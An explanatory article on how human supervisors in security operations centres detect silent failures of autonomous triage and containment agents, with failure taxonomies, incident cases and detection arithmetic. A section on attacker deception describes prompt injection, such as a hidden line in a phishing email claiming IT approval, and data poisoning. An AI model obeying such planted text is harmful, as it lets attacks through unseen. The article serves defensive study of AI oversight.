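# Testing whether human supervisors notice when autonomous cyber-defence systems fail

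## What autonomous cyber-defence systems do and who supervises them

An autonomous cyber-defence system is software that detects, investigates or responds to attacks on a computer network without a person approving each step. Organisations use these systems to sort security alerts, close the ones that look harmless, and cut off machines or accounts that an attacker appears to control. A human supervisor is responsible for watching the system and stepping in when it goes wrong. The software can fail while everything on the screen still looks normal, and the organisation's protection then depends on whether the supervisor notices. One way to test this is to make the system fail on purpose, under controlled conditions, and record whether the supervisor reports it and how soon.

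### The security operations centre

The supervisor usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and workplace that monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. A SOC relies on logs, the records that mail servers, laptops, firewalls and login services keep of events such as a user signing in or a program starting. Central software collects the logs, compares them with rules or statistical models of normal behaviour, and produces an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern. According to John Hubbard, who writes for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, staff then triage the alerts, investigate the ones that matter and respond to real attacks. Triage is the initial sorting of alerts into probable attacks and probable false alarms. The response includes containment, which limits damage before the cleanup is done, for instance by disconnecting an infected laptop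 or disabling a stolen account.

Security operations centre (SOC) teams are small for the hours they cover. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock and that the most common team size is two to ten people. Ten people working forty-hour weeks can keep little more than two on duty at a time. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes four tiers of staff: the first monitors and triages, the second investigates and contains, the third hunts for hidden attackers and tunes the detection tools, and the fourth handles policy and risk.

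Estimates of the number of daily alerts vary widely. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the figure for enterprises at more than 3,000 and says that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a vendor's survey, reports a median of roughly 100, though a few very large networks raise the mean to close to 1,000. Most alerts are false alarms, with estimates cited by Mohsin and colleagues running as high as 99%. This explains the appeal of software that closes alerts by itself.

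### One alert from log entry to action

Suppose an employee receives an email asking her to confirm her password and presses the "report" button. The mail system logs the report, and a policy turns the log entry into an alert. If her employer runs Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, the agent starts when the alert appears. An agent here is a program that plans and carries out a task of several steps, usually with a large language model at its core. This one assigns the alert to itself, tags the incident, which is the case file for related alerts, and examines the evidence. If it judges the message malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. If it judges the report a false alarm, it closes the alert without a person having approved any of these steps.

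When the agent wrongly marks a harmless message as malicious, the message goes to an analyst, who will probably find the mistake in the course of ordinary work. A malicious message wrongly marked as harmless leaves the queue, and nobody has to look at it again. Analysts can still check the agent's decisions, because it records its reasoning for every alert. They can filter the queue by the agent's tag, read the explanation and change the classification, but this review is optional and happens only after the agent has classified the message. Pausing the agent requires security administrator rights, so an analyst who notices a problem may first have to persuade someone else to act.

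Suppose that a colleague did type in his password, and the attacker is using his account to move through the network. Another Microsoft function, automatic attack disruption, combines signals from mail, devices and login services into one incident, identifies which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and disables or isolates them. Staff learn of this from a yellow banner on the incident page. They can exempt particular accounts or devices beforehand, which Microsoft advises against, and they can undo any action afterwards. Microsoft claims a confidence of 99% or higher for containment actions and defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks. High precision means few wrongful lockouts, but it does not measure how many attacks the function never acted on.

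Elsewhere in the same product family, remedies can still require approval in advance. In an automated investigation, Microsoft's software classifies each piece of evidence as malicious, suspicious or no threats found, and picks a remedy such as quarantining a file. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, the customer decides whether the remedy takes effect at once or waits for a person's approval, with intermediate settings that require approval only for certain folders. A request that nobody answers expires after seven days and counts as rejected. Microsoft recommends full automation and has made it the default for most new customers since August 2020. Even at the "semi" setting, attack disruption can contain devices without manual approval, so a manager would be wrong to assume that "semi" means a person approves every action.

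### Degrees of human control

Mohsin and colleagues sort these arrangements into five levels, modelled on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on its own initiative | Reads logs and carries out each response by hand |
| 1 | Scores alerts and suggests actions | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Prepares a response, such as isolating a critical server | Approves or rejects it before it takes effect |
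| 3 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses, isolates machines | Reviews from time to time, and steps in when the software flags doubt or a new kind of attack |
| 4 | Hunts for threats, contains them, starts recovery, updates its own detection models | Audits occasionally and sets policy |

Security staff often use a shorter set of terms. A person "in the loop" decides, one "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and one "out of the loop" sees results later, if at all. A single product can work at several levels, depending on the task. The triage agent works at Level 3 when it closes a phishing report and much nearer Level 1 when it hands a malicious one to an analyst.

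At Level 3, the person's main cue to intervene comes from the software, which may not give that cue if it has failed. Mohsin and colleagues also express human involvement as a formula, H = 1 − A, where A is the degree of autonomy from 0 to 1. The formula defines how much control the design leaves to people, so an organisation has to measure separately how attentive they actually are.

There is still pressure to adopt the higher levels of autonomy. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, note that an agent that waits for human approval at every step loses its speed advantage. They want human operators to be able to observe the system and redirect or stop it, which requires somebody to notice when it needs stopping. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, use a similar scale and rate its top level as hard to audit.

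### How far such systems are in use

Triage tools of this kind are already sold and used in live networks. Microsoft's agent is generally available for phishing reports, and its handling of cloud and identity alerts is in preview. Microsoft reports that one customer, St. Luke's University Health Network, saves nearly 200 hours a month because the agent handles thousands of false phishing alerts. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a similar agent that by default waits five minutes after an alert for late log entries, then takes about a minute to give a verdict with a stated level of confidence. Google Cloud also advertises help with closing alerts automatically. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that in June 2026 Google said the agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts and that analysts keep control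 of "critical, high-impact actions". These figures come from the sellers and measure only volume and hours saved, so a customer cannot tell from them how many closed alerts deserved a second look.

It is harder to say how many SOCs let software act alone, because the survey figures below don't separate out those in which software closes alerts or contains machines without approval. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 respondents, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have those tools in a defined workflow. In Kohgadai's figures, 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Question wording may account for much of the gap between 79% and 40%, since "AI or ML tools" covers much more than triage agents. SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 SOC Survey* (2026) adds that most SOCs have yet to work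 through what AI means for staffing and accountability, which suggests that in some of them nobody has clearly taken on the supervisor's job.

Academic and military laboratories are developing more ambitious agents that defend a whole network by themselves. Researchers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated network, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour over many rounds. Lohn and colleagues found in June 2023 that no organisation had deployed such a system operationally. The simulations were tiny compared with a real company's network. One well-known competition used thirteen computers and 158 possible defensive actions, of which the winning entry considered 36. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, still found no practical use a year later. In the simulator they studied,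 the defending agent sees every move the attacker makes by default, and its performance depended on that. They thought a 5% chance of spotting a newly opened session was more realistic. By April 2025 QinetiQ, a British defence contractor, had moved an agent from simulation into a more realistic test environment, but it still listed acceptance rules and cooperation between agents and human operators among the work to do before deployment. The supervisors an organisation can test today are mostly people who watch commercial triage and containment tools.

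### Testing the tool and testing the supervisor

A fault is an underlying defect or disturbance, such as a lost log source or a wrong rule, and a failure occurs when a fault stops the system from doing its job. For example, an organisation can run Microsoft's triage agent under an ordinary user account, and when that account's login expires, the agent stops until someone renews the login. The expired login is the fault, and the failure is that incoming alerts go untriaged. Some faults cause no failure, as when an administrator renews the login before the next alert arrives.

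A silent failure raises no alarm and leaves the system looking healthy. Analysts can give the same agent written feedback, which it stores as lessons and applies to similar emails later. If an analyst mistakenly taught it to trust file-sharing invitations from a certain outside company, and an attacker then took over a mailbox there, the agent would close the attacker's messages as false alarms. Its performance page shows daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used, all of which could stay normal. Other types of failure leave clearer traces, but a supervisor would find this one only by opening some of the closed alerts.

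A security team can check the tool by sending a test signal, a harmless imitation of a threat. For example, it might email a fake phishing message to one of its own accounts, report it, and look at the agent's verdict. If the agent calls the message harmless, the team has found a defect in the agent. The result would be the same whether or not the supervisor was watching. QinetiQ's evaluation was an elaborate test of this sort. It measured how well a simulated military network carried out its missions with and without attacks, and whether the agent helped or hindered.

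To check the supervisor, the team makes the tool fail on purpose. It could plant the mistaken lesson, which is called an injected fault, then send several harmless phishing messages that the agent will now close and time how long the supervisor takes to report that something is wrong. This test measures how the supervisor responds to the agent's wrong verdicts. A good score on the first test is no evidence that the supervisor will do well on this one. The supervisor may even do worse, since people tend to check a reliable system less than they should, which psychologists call complacency.

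### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose testers observe a supervisor for 200 separate hours. They make the system fail in 100 of those hours and let it work normally in the other 100. Reporting a real failure is a hit, and not reporting it is a miss. Reporting a failure when the system is working is a false alarm, and not reporting one is a correct rejection. SOC staff also use "false alarm" for an alert about a harmless event, but here it means the supervisor's mistaken report about the system. The hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because a supervisor who reported a failure every hour would score 100%.

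Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, therefore combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a person tells failure from normal operation. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

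The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the area under the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. Eighty per cent lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.80) is 0.842. Likewise, z(0.05) is −1.645.

If the supervisor scores 80 hits and 5 false alarms, then d′ = 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and c = −(0.842 − 1.645)/2, or about 0.40. The theory assumes that the strength of the evidence of failure varies from hour to hour, following one bell curve in normal hours and another, equally wide, in failure hours. A d′ of 2.49 means that the curves' centres are about two and a half standard deviations apart, which is a clear separation; at 0 the supervisor would be guessing. A c of 0 would put the threshold for reporting midway between the centres. At 0.40 the threshold is higher, so the supervisor needs stronger evidence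 before reporting and misses some real failures in order to avoid false alarms.

A colleague with 95 hits and 20 false alarms has the same d′, 2.49, but a different criterion, −0.40. The two supervisors can tell a failing system from a working one equally well, and the colleague's hit rate is much higher only because the colleague is more willing to report a failure. An instruction to report on weaker evidence might raise the first supervisor's hit rate to the colleague's, but it would also lead to more false alarms. It would do little for a supervisor with a d′ near zero, who needs better evidence on the screen or better training in reading it.

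## How these systems fail and what a supervisor can see

A supervisor's d′ depends on how much evidence of a failure appears on the screen, and some failures leave far more evidence than others. An autonomous cyber-defence system can lose its input, miss an attack, block legitimate activity, report an action that never took effect, or become outdated as the network changes. An attacker can also deceive it or take control of it. The three incidents described below, at Equifax, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, were failures of conventional security tools rather than autonomous agents, but they are still informative because autonomous systems read the same logs and rely on the same kinds of sensor.

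### Lost or stale input

A log source can stop sending data because a password or certificate expires, an update breaks the collecting software, or someone changes a firewall rule. Log entries may also arrive hours late, or the system may check events against a list of staff and machines that is months out of date. The detection rules keep running on whatever data remain. Fewer events usually mean fewer alerts, so the supervisor sees only a shorter queue, which looks the same as a quiet day. A stopped source can go unnoticed for months unless each source sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working.

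At Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, a device that inspected the traffic of an online system called ACIS needed a valid digital certificate to read encrypted traffic. The certificate expired and nobody renewed it. According to the House Oversight Committee (2018), which investigated the breach for the US House of Representatives, the device had been inactive for 19 months when Equifax replaced the certificate. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, puts the expiry later, about ten months before the break-in. On either account, the device had stopped reading encrypted traffic well before the attackers arrived on 13 May 2017.

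The attack on Equifax lasted 76 days. The intruders found a file of unencrypted passwords, sent 9,000 queries to 48 databases and located unprotected personal data 265 times. Equifax's staff discovered the intrusion on 29 July, when they installed a new certificate on the monitoring device and immediately saw suspicious traffic. They recognised the attack as soon as they could see the traffic, so they had missed it earlier for lack of evidence rather than through poor judgement.

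Some evidence of the fault had existed for six months. Security Boulevard's *Equifax Data Breach Could Have Been Entirely Preventable* (2018) quotes an entry of 20 January 2017 in an internal list of vulnerabilities, which recorded that the inspection devices lacked certificates and that this limited the view of web-based attacks. Equifax did not repair the fault in time. It had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, so one more missing certificate would hardly have stood out.

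A partial loss is harder to see than a complete one, because the source still appears to be reporting. At about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring agents (small data-collecting programs, unrelated to language models) began disrupting log uploads from several cloud services. Microsoft detected it on 5 September, between two and three days later, according to the company's own review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Microsoft's engineers had triggered the bug while fixing a different fault in the log collection service. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the affected products included Entra, which handles logins, and Sentinel, which many customers use as their central log software.

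The customers' own supervisors were in a worse position than Microsoft's engineers, because the missing log entries had never reached them. Business Insider saw a notice in which Microsoft told customers that the problem had lasted from 2 to 19 September, so customers cannot have received it until at least 17 days after the gap opened. For some services the problem continued until 3 October, according to passages of Microsoft's review reproduced by CISO2CISO. If a company ran a triage agent on those logs, the agent would have been searching incomplete records, and nothing on the company's own screens would have shown that entries were missing.

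### Missed attacks

A system can miss an attack in two ways. Either no rule matches the attacker's behaviour and no alert appears, or an alert appears and the software closes it as harmless. In the first case, the supervisor has nothing to look at. In the second, the supervisor can look at the closed alert and its written explanation, but it is in a list of alerts that were nearly all closed correctly. Both kinds of miss can go unnoticed until something outside the system reveals the attack, such as a ransom demand or a call from a bank.

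For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. As the practitioners handed work to language models, they were worrying less about false alarms and more about attacks being missed because people rely too heavily on the model. The interviews don't measure how often this happens.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how often language-model agents wrongly dismiss alerts. They built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, by replaying four days of recorded logs, which contained a staged attack, through working log-analysis software. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack and 1,022 were harmless. The agent received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding logs as it chose, and then either dismissed the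 alert or escalated it to a human analyst. The researchers kept the correct answers hidden until scoring.

They compared five common ways of organising such an agent, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest ran up to three searches, then decided. Others searched step by step, took a majority vote among three investigations, or reviewed their own verdict before finishing. The simplest was also the cheapest and did best, but it still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 40.4%, while the worst dismissed 70.2%.

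Missed attacks were more common when searches returned nothing. In the step-by-step approach, known as ReAct, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For harmless alerts, it made almost no difference whether the searches found anything. Across all five approaches, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals followed investigations that retrieved no records. An empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing, but none of the five approaches checked whether the agent had searched widely enough before it closed the alert.

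This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise. Two other results suggest that poor searching was a large part of the problem. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one of the five approaches, so the evidence was usually there. The simplest approach and ReAct both retrieved records for 120 of the attack alerts, and of these they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often retrieved no records.

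Four of the five approaches also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although dismissal is the riskier decision. Self-review made matters worse. In one approach, it corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. A note that the agent has double-checked its work should therefore give a supervisor little confidence in the verdict.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the job among several components. A Strategist decides what to search for and commits to a verdict. An Adversary, which receives the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, challenges that verdict. A Judge makes the final decision or requests more evidence, and it requires stronger grounds to close an alert than to escalate one. A conventional program runs the searches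 and records separately whether each one found something, found nothing or failed to run. On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attack alerts, lowering the false-negative rate from 40.4% to 3.1%. However, it sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the other approaches.

The reviewing components probably contributed little to that fall. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the complete system. On the full set, the final decision differed from the Strategist's verdict 31 times, and every change removed a false alarm. The improvement in catching attacks seems to have come from how the Strategist gathered and weighed evidence. Its instructions included a warning that, for alerts about scanning and other reconnaissance, the alert itself is often the only sign of an attack. That advice suited the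 test, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web reconnaissance. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to a company's own network. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that were not web reconnaissance, though five is too few to support a conclusion. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording with more varied attacks, but that recording belongs to the same public family of datasets. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once and found only the original alert, and the Adversary and Judge both accepted the dismissal. Because the attacks were recordings, the attacker also could not change tactics in response to the defence. The main comparison used a model from April 2025, so newer models might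 produce different rates.

The study did not test whether human analysts would notice the wrong dismissals, but its figures give an idea of the difficulty. Under the simplest approach, about one in 12 closed alerts belonged to the attack. Under AIDA, seven in 1,017 did, or about one in 145. A supervisor who opened closed alerts at random would have to read about twelve times as many to find one of AIDA's mistakes.

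### Wrong containment of legitimate activity

Ordinary work can look like an attack. An administrator who runs a script on two hundred machines at midnight behaves much like an intruder spreading through the network, and an employee who logs in from an airport abroad may look like someone using a stolen password. If the system's rules are too broad, or it links unrelated events into one incident, it disables the account or isolates the machine. The supervisor can see the action on the incident page, and the affected employee usually phones to complain.

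This is normally the easiest failure to notice, but it can go undetected when nobody is using what the system has blocked. If the software isolates a backup server on a Friday evening, staff may not find out until they need to restore a file. If it blocks a supplier's emails, the intended recipients don't know that anything was sent. Complaints may also go to the IT help desk, whose staff could unlock one account after another without telling the SOC that its software is at fault.

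The CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 shows how quickly people notice when security software stops them from working. CrowdStrike makes a sensor that runs on customers' computers and looks for attacks. According to the company's post-incident review, it released a configuration update for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The update required 21 input values but the sensor's code supplied only 20, so the sensor tried to read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it, but many of the crashed machines needed repair by hand.

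The cause was a defective update rather than a mistaken decision to contain a machine, but the effect on users was much the same because a security tool had put a healthy computer out of service. Users could detect the failure without a dashboard or training. The faults at Equifax and Microsoft removed information without disrupting anyone's work. One lasted many months and the other more than two days before anyone detected or acted on it. Three incidents are too few to establish typical delays, and published cases probably make silent failures look rarer and shorter than they are, because undetected failures go unreported.

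### Actions reported but not carried out

A defence system usually blocks something by sending a command to a firewall, a login service or a program on the user's laptop. Some systems record success as soon as the recipient accepts the command, but the action may still have no effect. The laptop might be switched off, or the account that issues the commands might have lost its permissions. A new firewall rule does nothing if an older rule above it already lets the traffic through. An attacker who is already logged in may stay connected after the password is disabled.

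The incident page then shows a machine as isolated while the attacker continues to use it. This can mislead a supervisor more than an empty screen would, because it gives them a reason to stop worrying and move on to the next case. The failure shows up as a mismatch between the reported state and the actual one, for example new network traffic from a machine that should have none. The supervisor will see this mismatch only by checking the machine, the firewall or the traffic directly.

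Poor connections make the problem more likely. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the report of a NATO workshop on military systems, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) expected agents on vehicles and other mobile platforms to lose contact regularly, and warned that this would severely impair any agent that depends on a communications link. Company laptops lose their network connections too. AIDA records a failed search separately from one that found nothing. A system could partly remedy the problem in a similar way, by recording whether a command was sent, accepted or confirmed to have taken effect, instead of showing all three as "done".

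### Gradual drift as the network changes

A system can also go wrong without breaking if the network it defends changes. When a company moves its files to a new cloud service, buys a competitor or lets half its staff work from home, the system's rules and statistical models still describe the old network. Attackers also change their methods. Thurner and colleagues defined model drift for their interviewees as a language model performing worse over time or falling out of line with changing security conditions.

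When drift makes the system raise more false alarms, analysts notice because their workload grows. Drift can also make the system treat increasing amounts of suspicious behaviour as normal, which leaves analysts with a welcome drop in alerts to review. The visible signs are slow changes in figures such as the share of alerts the system closes, the number of exemptions or the number of verdicts analysts overturn. These figures can also change for innocent reasons.

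A hypothetical example shows why people overlook a gradual decline. Suppose a system misses 5% of attacks in January, and the rate rises by half a percentage point a week. After a year it misses 31%. If the company faces ten real attacks a month, the expected number of misses has risen from one every two months to about three a month. No week looks different from the one before, and nobody can count the misses until someone discovers them. A supervisor who compares today with yesterday will see nothing, so they have to compare the system's performance with a fixed point in the past or check it against a set of cases with known answers.

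A sudden change can also look like drift to the customer. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on the 300-alert subset with five other language models, without changing its procedure. One caught 9.3% of the attack alerts, and another caught all of them but raised many more false alarms. A small model did better overall than two that were many times larger. If a vendor replaced the model inside a triage agent, the customer might see the same screens and style of explanation even if the system now missed attacks at a very different rate.

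### Capture or deception by an attacker

An attacker can deceive a system by planting misleading material in the data it reads, and will try to keep the resulting failure silent. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text inside an email, a file name or a log entry works as an instruction to the model. A phishing message might contain a hidden line stating that the IT department has approved it and that the alert needs no further action. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples or feedback the system learns from, so that it later accepts malicious behaviour as normal. Thurner and colleagues left both techniques off the list of risks they presented to practitioners, but the practitioners repeatedly raised them.

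Deception leaves traces, because the planted text stays in the logs and the agent's explanation may refer to it. But the explanation can be reasonable given the false evidence, so a supervisor who reads only the explanation has little reason to object. To uncover the deception, the supervisor has to check the original email or log entry, or call the IT department.

In a capture, an attacker obtains administrator rights over the defence system and can then exempt a stolen account from containment, switch off a rule or have the system lock out the defenders. Such changes normally appear in an audit log of administrators' actions, often as one routine-looking line among many, but an attacker with sufficient rights may be able to delete that line or stop the logging. Because the attacker now influences what the supervisor's screen shows, evidence of the capture has to come from somewhere the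 attacker does not control, such as a copy of the audit log on a separate system.

Kott and colleagues suggested running several agents side by side, such as three different implementations that vote on the next action. This would help if an attacker captured one of them, but much less if all three read false evidence from the same logs or shared a weakness. In ALERT-BENCH, the approach that took a majority vote among three investigations by the same model still dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts, and 26 of the 225 got past all five approaches. A supervisor who saw only the votes would have seen the agents agree fully on those 26.

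## The steps from a failure to a human intervention

A failure can leave plenty of evidence and still go unnoticed. For a supervisor to intervene usefully, five things have to happen. The failure has to leave a trace, such as a gap in the logs or a wrongly closed alert, and the trace has to reach a screen the supervisor uses. The supervisor has to look at it, recognise it as a malfunction, and act in time to limit the harm.

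Nuclear safety analysts divide up human actions in much the same way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* models an operator's action as detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Analysts calculate the probability of human error from the ways each of these can fail. The method starts with the operator, but in a SOC the evidence may never reach a screen. Researchers would also need to measure its error rates again before applying them to security staff.

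### The chance of success as a product

The chance that the supervisor intervenes in time is the product of five probabilities:

P(intervenes in time) = P(trace) × P(on screen | trace) × P(looks | on screen) × P(recognises | looks) × P(acts in time | recognises)

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, P(looks | on screen) is the share of cases with the trace on screen in which the supervisor looks at it. Each probability is calculated only from the cases that passed the previous step, so multiplying them is valid even if the steps influence one another.

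Suppose a triage agent has started closing phishing messages as harmless, and the five probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. Their product is 0.18, so the supervisor intervenes in time in 18% of cases. The weakest step is the third, in which the supervisor looks, at 0.30. Perfecting the other four steps would raise the result only to 30%, whereas raising this one to 0.60 would raise it to 37%. The product can never be higher than its smallest factor, and it can be low even when every factor is high. For example, five steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 59%.

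The figures have to come from the same conditions. A recognition rate from a classroom exercise, where everyone expects a fault, will probably be too high for an ordinary night shift, when supervisors' attention also declines over the hours.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) shows how such steps fail in a different kind of system, a personal assistant built on language models that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. The paper analyses 22 silent failures over eight weeks. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one case, a program switched to an unfiltered mode and recorded this in its log, but nobody read the line for five days. In another, the owner saw an error message two days running. Several programs had passed it along, each removing some detail, and the remaining text, "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", did not show that a supplier's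 free quota had run out. Three alarms failed during a nine-hour outage. A quiet-hours filter suppressed the messages, one check recorded a warning without sending it to anybody, and a restart script reported success without testing whether the system was running.

*Cognitive Augmentation for Network Defense* (Emge, 2013), a US Air Force thesis, describes an experiment in which 19 administrators each supervised a small simulated network in four 20-minute runs, each with a different degree of automation. Under full automation, they only had to watch the software and report errors, and Emge saw administrators reading and chatting. In one fully automated run, the software failed, apparently by accident. The administrator did not notice, and 67.5% of the alerts in that run went unresolved.

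Emge attributed the miss to automation bias, which includes overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. But the administrator's interface listed alerts, actions and resolved alerts in a colour-coded log, so the trace of the failure probably appeared on screen. The administrator may not have looked at it, or may have looked and seen nothing wrong. These problems would need different remedies. One failure is also not enough to estimate a detection rate.

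### Heartbeats and alarms on missing data

A heartbeat reveals a complete stoppage faster than most other channels. If a log source sends one every minute and an alarm sounds after three fail to arrive, the supervisor can know within minutes. But a program can keep sending heartbeats while it loses half its records or closes attack alerts as harmless. The program that checks the heartbeats can also stop. In Wu's system, a watchdog, a program that monitors other programs, was down for seven days because nothing monitored it. To remedy this, Wu had the watchdog keep updating a file and a separate job check the file's age.

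The simplest alarm on missing data compares the number of log entries received with the normal number for that hour. It catches a source that has stopped sending entries while its heartbeat continues. It misses small losses because they fall within normal variation, and a threshold tight enough to catch them would cause a false alarm every public holiday.

Numbering the records can expose much smaller losses. *Architectural Tactics for Big Data Cybersecurity Analytic Systems* (2018) describes a monitor that checks the sequence numbers of NetFlow records, which summarise the traffic between computers. If the numbers are out of order, the monitor warns an administrator that records are missing from that stream. Even one missing record can matter, because it may summarise the theft of a large amount of data. However, a device that never creates a record leaves no gap in the numbering, so an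 inspection device that cannot read encrypted traffic, like the one at Equifax, would pass this check.

An organisation with limited time has to decide which sources to cover first. Mohsin and colleagues single out domain controllers, the servers that handle logins on many company networks, because missing logs from them can hide an attacker's movement between machines. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the Google-owned firm's investigations of break-ins, recommends an alarm for any log that stops unexpectedly, since attackers switch off logging to hide their activity. It also recommends regular checks that critical machines are producing the expected records.

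Heartbeats and missing-data alarms do not detect wrong decisions. If the agent receives every log entry and still closes an alert about a real attack, the heartbeat will look normal and no alarm will sound.

### Periodic test signals

A test signal can reveal a wrong decision because it goes through the whole process, from log entry to verdict. Suppose a team sends one every T days, and a silent failure persists until a test finds it. If the failure is equally likely to begin at any moment between two tests, the wait for the next test averages T/2 days and is at most T. A weekly test therefore finds the failure after 3.5 days on average and seven at worst.

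This assumes that the test always works. If each test has only a probability p of exposing the failure, independently of the others, the team needs 1/p tests on average. The first comes after T/2 days and the rest follow at intervals of T:

mean delay = T(1/p − 1/2)

With a weekly test that works half the time, the mean delay is 10.5 days.

Safety engineers have long dealt with the same problem. As Zio (2024) explains in *Availability*, safety systems generally stand idle until an accident, so their components need periodic tests. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include a term for defects that the test does not probe. For rare faults and short tests, the average probability that the component is out of action is approximately

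Q = Q₀ + (1 − Q₀)λT/2

where λ is the number of new faults per day and Q₀ is the probability of a defect that the test cannot find. If a new fault appears every 100 days on average, the team tests weekly and Q₀ is 2%, then Q is about 5.4%. Daily testing brings it down to about 2.5%, but no amount of testing brings it below 2%.

In a SOC, Q₀ depends on how varied the test signals are. A fake phishing message that always uses the same wording and goes to the same mailbox tests only one path through the system. An agent that has wrongly learned to trust one company's file-sharing invitations could pass this test every week. A periodic test also misses most intermittent failures. A six-hour log gap, for example, has less than a 4% chance of coinciding with a weekly test.

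### Comparison with a second tool

A second tool can show that an action never took effect, as when a firewall records traffic from a supposedly isolated laptop. Comparing the two tools misses any failure that affects both, such as the loss of a log source they both depend on.

Two channels that each catch half of all failures will together catch 75% if their misses are independent, because the chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.5. If the same fault disables both, the second adds nothing. This is partly why the longest failure Wu reports, a backup that did not work, lasted 60 days. The operating system was blocking the backup program's access to a disk and also blocking the diagnostic tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned empty results, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal.

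Somebody also has to settle disagreements between tools. *Strategies for Intrusion Monitoring in Cloud Services* (2024) considers two log servers supervised by a third. If an attacker disables the third and alters the logs on one of the others, the cloud provider may be unable to tell which version is correct. A human supervisor would know something was wrong but have no reliable record to work from.

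### Sampling closed alerts

People sometimes notice failures by reading what a system produces. Wu estimates that people found about 70% of the silent failures this way, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing during most of them. That share partly reflects how Wu chose the cases, since faults that the tests caught never became silent failures. Wu and an AI assistant also classified the cases without independent raters. The owner of a personal assistant has only a few messages a day to read, but a triage agent may close thousands of alerts, so its supervisor can read only a sample.

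Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them wrongly, and the supervisor reviews 100 at random. Each reviewed alert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a wrong closure, so the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The sample therefore contains a wrong closure on about 9.5% of days. If the reviewer recognises 70% of the wrong closures they see, the chance of noticing one on a given day is

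1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.7)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6.8%

If that chance is the same every day, the mean wait is 1/0.068, or about 15 days. In that time the agent wrongly closes about 150 alerts. The reviewer has a 12% chance of finding nothing in the first 30 days.

The table compares this with four ways of improving the review. In the last row, the supervisor samples only from closed alerts for which the agent's searches returned no records. Tsegai and colleagues found that wrong dismissals were much more common among such alerts. The row assumes 1,000 such alerts a day, including five of the ten wrong closures.

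| Daily review | Sample contains a wrong closure | Reviewer notices one | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random, 70% recognised | 9.5% | 6.8% | 15 days |
| 100 at random, all recognised | 9.5% | 9.5% | 10.5 days |
| 300 at random, 70% recognised | 26% | 19% | 5.3 days |
| 500 at random, 70% recognised | 39% | 30% | 3.4 days |
| 100 from alerts with no records, 70% recognised | 39% | 30% | 3.4 days |

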